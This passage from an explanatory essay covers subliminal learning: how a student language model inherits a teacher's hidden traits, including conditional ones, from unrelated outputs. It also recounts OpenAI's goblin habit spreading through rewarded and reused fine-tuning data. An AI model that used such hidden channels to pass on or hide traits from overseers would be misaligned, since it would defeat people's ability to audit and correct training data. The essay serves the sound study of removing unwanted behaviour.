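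Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which rests on this shared starting point. A short calculation gives the idea. Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of inputs, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that gives the change in each output when any weight changes. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

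s = η JᵀJΔ

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · s = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models had started from different weights, their outputs would also differ for reasons unrelated to the trait, and the argument would fail. The calculation gives only the direction of a small step, not how much of the trait the student will acquire.

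The shop's replay meets this condition, because the student is the day 2 checkpoint and the teacher is the same model a few days or weeks later. Even if the engineers deleted every conversation about refunds, the remaining replies about couriers would come from a model that had learned the refund rule.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the effect extends beyond favourite animals. They trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when they trained only the attention layers of both models. A control student, trained on answers to the same instructions from a model that hadn't been taught to count letters, stayed at 26.6%.

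Another of their experiments is closer to the refund rule because the behavior depended on a condition. The teacher answered in French whenever a message contained a female name. After training on the teacher's number lists, the student answered in French to 23.5% of messages with female names and none of those with male names.

In that experiment, however, the student learned from 90,000 lists and from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. The shop would train on the text alone. When Dubiński and colleagues used only text for this trait, they needed 4.5 million lists. In another task, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, the student learned the format of the answers from text alone but nothing about their values. A few weeks of a shop's conversations would therefore probably pass on a narrow rule only weakly, if at all.

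### How far the effect extends

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the training prompt, but in only 12.9% without it. The untrained model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers.

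Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. This is only partly reassuring for the shop, because an agent usually works under the same system prompt every day, and the shop may well be training a LoRA adapter.

Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all the weights, in a model with 160 million weights. They also found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, so a shared base isn't strictly necessary. It matters a great deal for the strength of the effect, though. They counted the students that chose the teacher's animal more often than any student in a control group:

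| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Typical rise among these students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The figures come from small models with preferences for animals, so they may not carry over to a large agent's working habits. Still, replaying an agent's own data matches the first row, where the effect is by far the strongest.

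As a precaution, an unrelated model could reword the retained conversations before training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that subliminal learning requires shared starting weights, and cites experiments in which paraphrasing the data or shuffling its numbers destroyed the signal. But rewording might not remove everything. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched them only in frequency. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in their smaller models, but only 5% to 36% in a second family of models.

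Each of these experiments starts with a clean student and a separate teacher, and none undoes a lesson. So it remains unknown how much of a removed lesson an agent would relearn from its own later work.

### The goblins in OpenAI's models

A habit can also spread visibly through reused data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

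OpenAI traced the habit to its training for "Nerdy", an optional personality in ChatGPT. A reward meant to encourage playful language had favoured answers with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers with and without the Nerdy prompt.

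OpenAI describes a loop much like the one in the shop. The reward made the words more common in the model's answers. Some of those answers became examples for later fine-tuning, which made the next model even more likely to use the words. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026 and never offered it with GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

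This is good evidence that removing the setting where a habit began may not remove the habit, but weaker evidence about how much the reused answers contributed. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly, and OpenAI doesn't report training a version without the reused answers. The words were visible in the data, so this isn't a case of subliminal learning.

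That visibility made the data easier to clean. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding agent. The instruction only suppresses the habit, and OpenAI published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction.

### Generating the later weeks again

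The shop can't filter its data so easily, because checking with a manager is sometimes right and the rule may have shaped replies that never mention a manager. To get closer to the agent that was never exposed, the engineers would have to produce new data for the weeks after day 3.

They would first restore the memory snapshot and the weight checkpoint, both from the night of day 2, so that neither could put the rule back into the other. From the later weeks they would keep only what the agent hadn't influenced, such as customers' opening messages, the courier's tracking data and the payment company's notices. The restored agent would then answer those messages in order, write its own notes and train each night on its own replies. It would have to do this in a simulation, because the shop has already paid the real refunds. In the one-weight model, this procedure gives the right answer of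 0, since an agent that starts at 0 produces examples with a target of 0.

The result is only an approximation with real customers, because their later messages were replies to the original agent. The engineers could stop each conversation after the agent's first reply, but the agent would then learn little about long complaints. They could instead use another model to simulate the customers, and the agent would learn partly from that model's predictions of how people behave.

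Either way, they need to know which text came from outside. The shop can prepare by recording who wrote each message and note and, if it was the agent, the exact version of its weights. The shop would have to start before the first mistake, since the text alone may not show which version wrote it.
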